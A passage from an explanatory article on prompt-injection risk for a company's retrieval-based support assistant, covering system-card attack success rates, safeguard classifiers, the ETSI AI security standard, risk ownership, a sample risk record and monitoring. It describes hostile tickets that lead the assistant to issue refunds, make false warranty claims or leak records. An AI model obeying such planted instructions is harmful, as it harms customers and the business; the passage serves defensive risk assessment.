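The choice of model greatly affects the remaining risk. An attacker was less likely to succeed in fifteen attempts against Opus 5 than in a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. Models in the same family can also differ widely. Against two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time.

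Anthropic also ran tests with adaptive attackers, and the next table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking. The safeguards were classifiers that inspect incoming text for injections and, in the browser test, another classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
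|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% and 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% and 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% and 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, but those successes broke 32.5% of the scenarios, so the measured risk depends heavily on the unit of counting. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about two thirds of the scenarios would have been broken, so the successful attacks were concentrated in a minority of them. The share of broken scenarios is close to the 34% that Kurakin and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Argon, though the two tests used different attackers and tasks.

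The right figure for the kettle company's estimate depends on the attacker. The rate per attempt suits a stranger who files one ticket and never learns what happened, while the rate per scenario suits someone who can practise. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually lack the advantages it gave its test attackers, since they don't know the details of the system and each new attempt increases the chance of detection. The first point applies well to a company's private assistant but less well to Copilot, which anyone can buy and study. The second holds only if the company looks for failed attempts.

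These tests could make Opus 5 look safer than it is. For the coding tasks, Anthropic tuned the attacker on earlier models, so an attacker tuned on Opus 5 might do better. In the browser tests, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% of scenarios. None of the tests involves a support desk's ticket store. Anthropic also chose browser scenarios in which the model was sure to see the attack, so the result corresponds to the later steps in the company's formula and does not measure retrieval.

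Figures from different system cards are hard to compare because the tests change. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in the computer-use test, so Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, VentureBeat reported that attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time in computer-use tasks, or 57.1% with safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker, but the attacker had probably improved too.

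The unit of measurement also differs between tests. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, 8.0% of the injections the model encountered succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so these percentages are not an attacker's overall chance of success.

The summary at the front of a system card can also mislead. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and argues that the card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. In the Opus 5 card's browser test, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Both rates fell to zero with safeguards. A company that calls a model directly from its own application would need to know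 which of those safeguards it gets.

### Who is entitled to accept the risk

David C says that risk owners need to know that some risk will remain and that no product can remove it. A risk owner should be able to pay for the loss and have the authority to switch the system off. The developer who built the kettle assistant usually can do neither, and a security team can estimate the risk but may not be entitled to accept it for the business.

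The three main harms might therefore need different owners. The head of customer support could accept the risk of undeserved refunds, because they come out of that department's budget. Whoever is responsible for customer records should decide about leaks. A delayed recall could injure people, so that decision belongs with senior management and the product safety team, who may well refuse to rely on the assistant at all.

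The most relevant standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI first published it in April 2025 as the technical specification TS 104 223, which David C's advice follows. On 8 December 2025, the day David C's article appeared, ETSI adopted a newer version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to publish or endorse the newer version. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

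ETSI assigns duties by role. The kettle company builds and runs its assistant, so it is both a developer and a system operator. It must document the business need, the security risks and the planned mitigations when it decides whether to create the system. It must then choose controls, taking into account their cost and its own tolerance for risk. ETSI says a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after these controls.

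If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. A model vendor can partly do this through its system card. The kettle company has to pass the warning on to its employees, and ETSI recommends including the possible impact and what to do about it. The warning should be more specific than "The assistant may make mistakes." It should say that customers' tickets can change what the assistant says, and that employees should check a warranty period in the manual before promising it to a customer.

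The warnings stop at the users, so customers whose phone numbers might leak never see them and have no say in the decision, although ETSI recommends helping affected people after an incident. A manager can accept a loss of the company's money, but accepting a loss of customers' privacy imposes the harm on someone else, which is a good reason to set a much lower tolerance for leaks than for refunds.

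ETSI also leaves gaps that matter for retrieval. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the three example attacks in its threat modelling clause is prompt injection. One is data poisoning, which ETSI defines as putting malicious data into training datasets. A company that worked only from those examples could miss both the planted refund order and the false warranty claim. NIST's 2025 guidance on attacks covers planted documents, but ETSI's reference list cites the 2023 edition. David C mentions that OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models. That ranking helps in deciding what to examine first, but it doesn't provide a rate for a particular system.

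### The written record

ETSI requires a documented assessment but doesn't specify a signature or an expiry date. Both are worth adding, because a signature shows who decided and an expiry date prevents a decision about one version of the system from covering every later version without review. The following record for the refund risk uses invented figures.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | A stranger's ticket leads to an undeserved refund |
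| Estimate | 0.7 a month, assuming five skilled attempts and employees who approve every request |
| Average loss | At most 56 a month (0.7 × 80) |
| Worst loss | 400 a day, the limit in the payment program |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Evidence | Results of the planted-ticket test, the model's system card, and a check for unlabelled import routes |
| Conditions | The refund cap, daily limit and approval rule stay in force |
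| Expiry | Six months after signature |

The estimate assumes that employees approve everything because Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to expect careful review. If the company wants to count human approval as reducing the risk, it should measure how well approval works. It could insert harmless test requests among the real ones and record how many employees refuse. Where human oversight is a risk control, ETSI requires developers or operators to design, verify and maintain technical measures that support it.

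The worst-case loss is the most reliable number in the record because it depends on a limit in the payment program, not on assumptions about attackers. The owner can reasonably accept the refund risk based on that number alone. Leaks have no equivalent cap unless the company also limits how many customer records the assistant may read in a session.

### Checking whether the estimate was right

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other programs. Developers also need to know what normal use looks like and what an attacker would want. ETSI requires operators to log the actions of the system and its users, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. A company could meet that requirement with logs that nobody reads, so the written record should specify who reads them and how often.

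A lack of incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the company would notice every successful attack and sees none in a year, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.25 a month at 95% confidence. If it would notice only half, the limit rises to 0.5.

The earlier steps in the estimate provide more data. Search returns ten hostile tickets a month in the optimistic version and 180 in the pessimistic one. By counting the hostile tickets that reach a prompt, the company could tell within a month which version is closer, at least for tickets it can recognise as hostile. To measure the others, it can repeat its planted-ticket test every month with text written in the style of a skilled attacker.

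Someone should also review blocked requests. If the program stops a refund request that the assistant made after reading a ticket, the request does no damage, but it shows that the model either followed a stranger's instructions or misinterpreted an employee's, and the reviewer should read the ticket to find out which.

Monitoring helps only if the company can respond. ETSI requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan, and recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For a RAG system, that includes removing a planted ticket from the knowledge base and from any summaries made from it. The kettle company should rehearse this recovery and time how long it takes to disconnect the ticket source and the refund tool.

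### What reopens the decision

ETSI requires operators and developers to address any security risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting. It also recommends treating a major update to an AI system as a new version and testing it again. For the kettle company, the following events should reopen the decision before the expiry date:

- a new model or a new version of the current one;
- a new source of documents, or a new group of people who can write to an old one;
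- a new tool, file format or place where answers appear;
- a successful attack, or a published attack on a similar system;
- monitoring results worse than the estimate in the record.

A model change is easy to overlook when the supplier hosts the model. A better model will usually lower the risk, but the contrast between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a switch can raise it sharply if the application lacks safeguards. ETSI recommends that developers help operators with model changes, for example by offering preview access and versioned interfaces, which let an operator stay on a particular version. The kettle company should use a versioned interface if its supplier offers one, and run its planted-ticket test on the new version before switching.

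New features need the same review even when they seem unrelated to security. If the assistant gains the ability to attach files to its answers, the list of exits is out of date. Microsoft found this when researchers used files generated by Copilot as a new way to extract data. The review can be short. For a new source, someone has to establish who can write to it, label it correctly and repeat the retrieval test.

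The company should also decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the record before it expires. The payment program can reject the assistant's refund requests after that date, while employees continue to issue refunds by hand. If the head of customer support forgets to review the risk, the support desk will be slower for a few days, which is a much smaller problem than a refund tool running for years on a forgotten approval.
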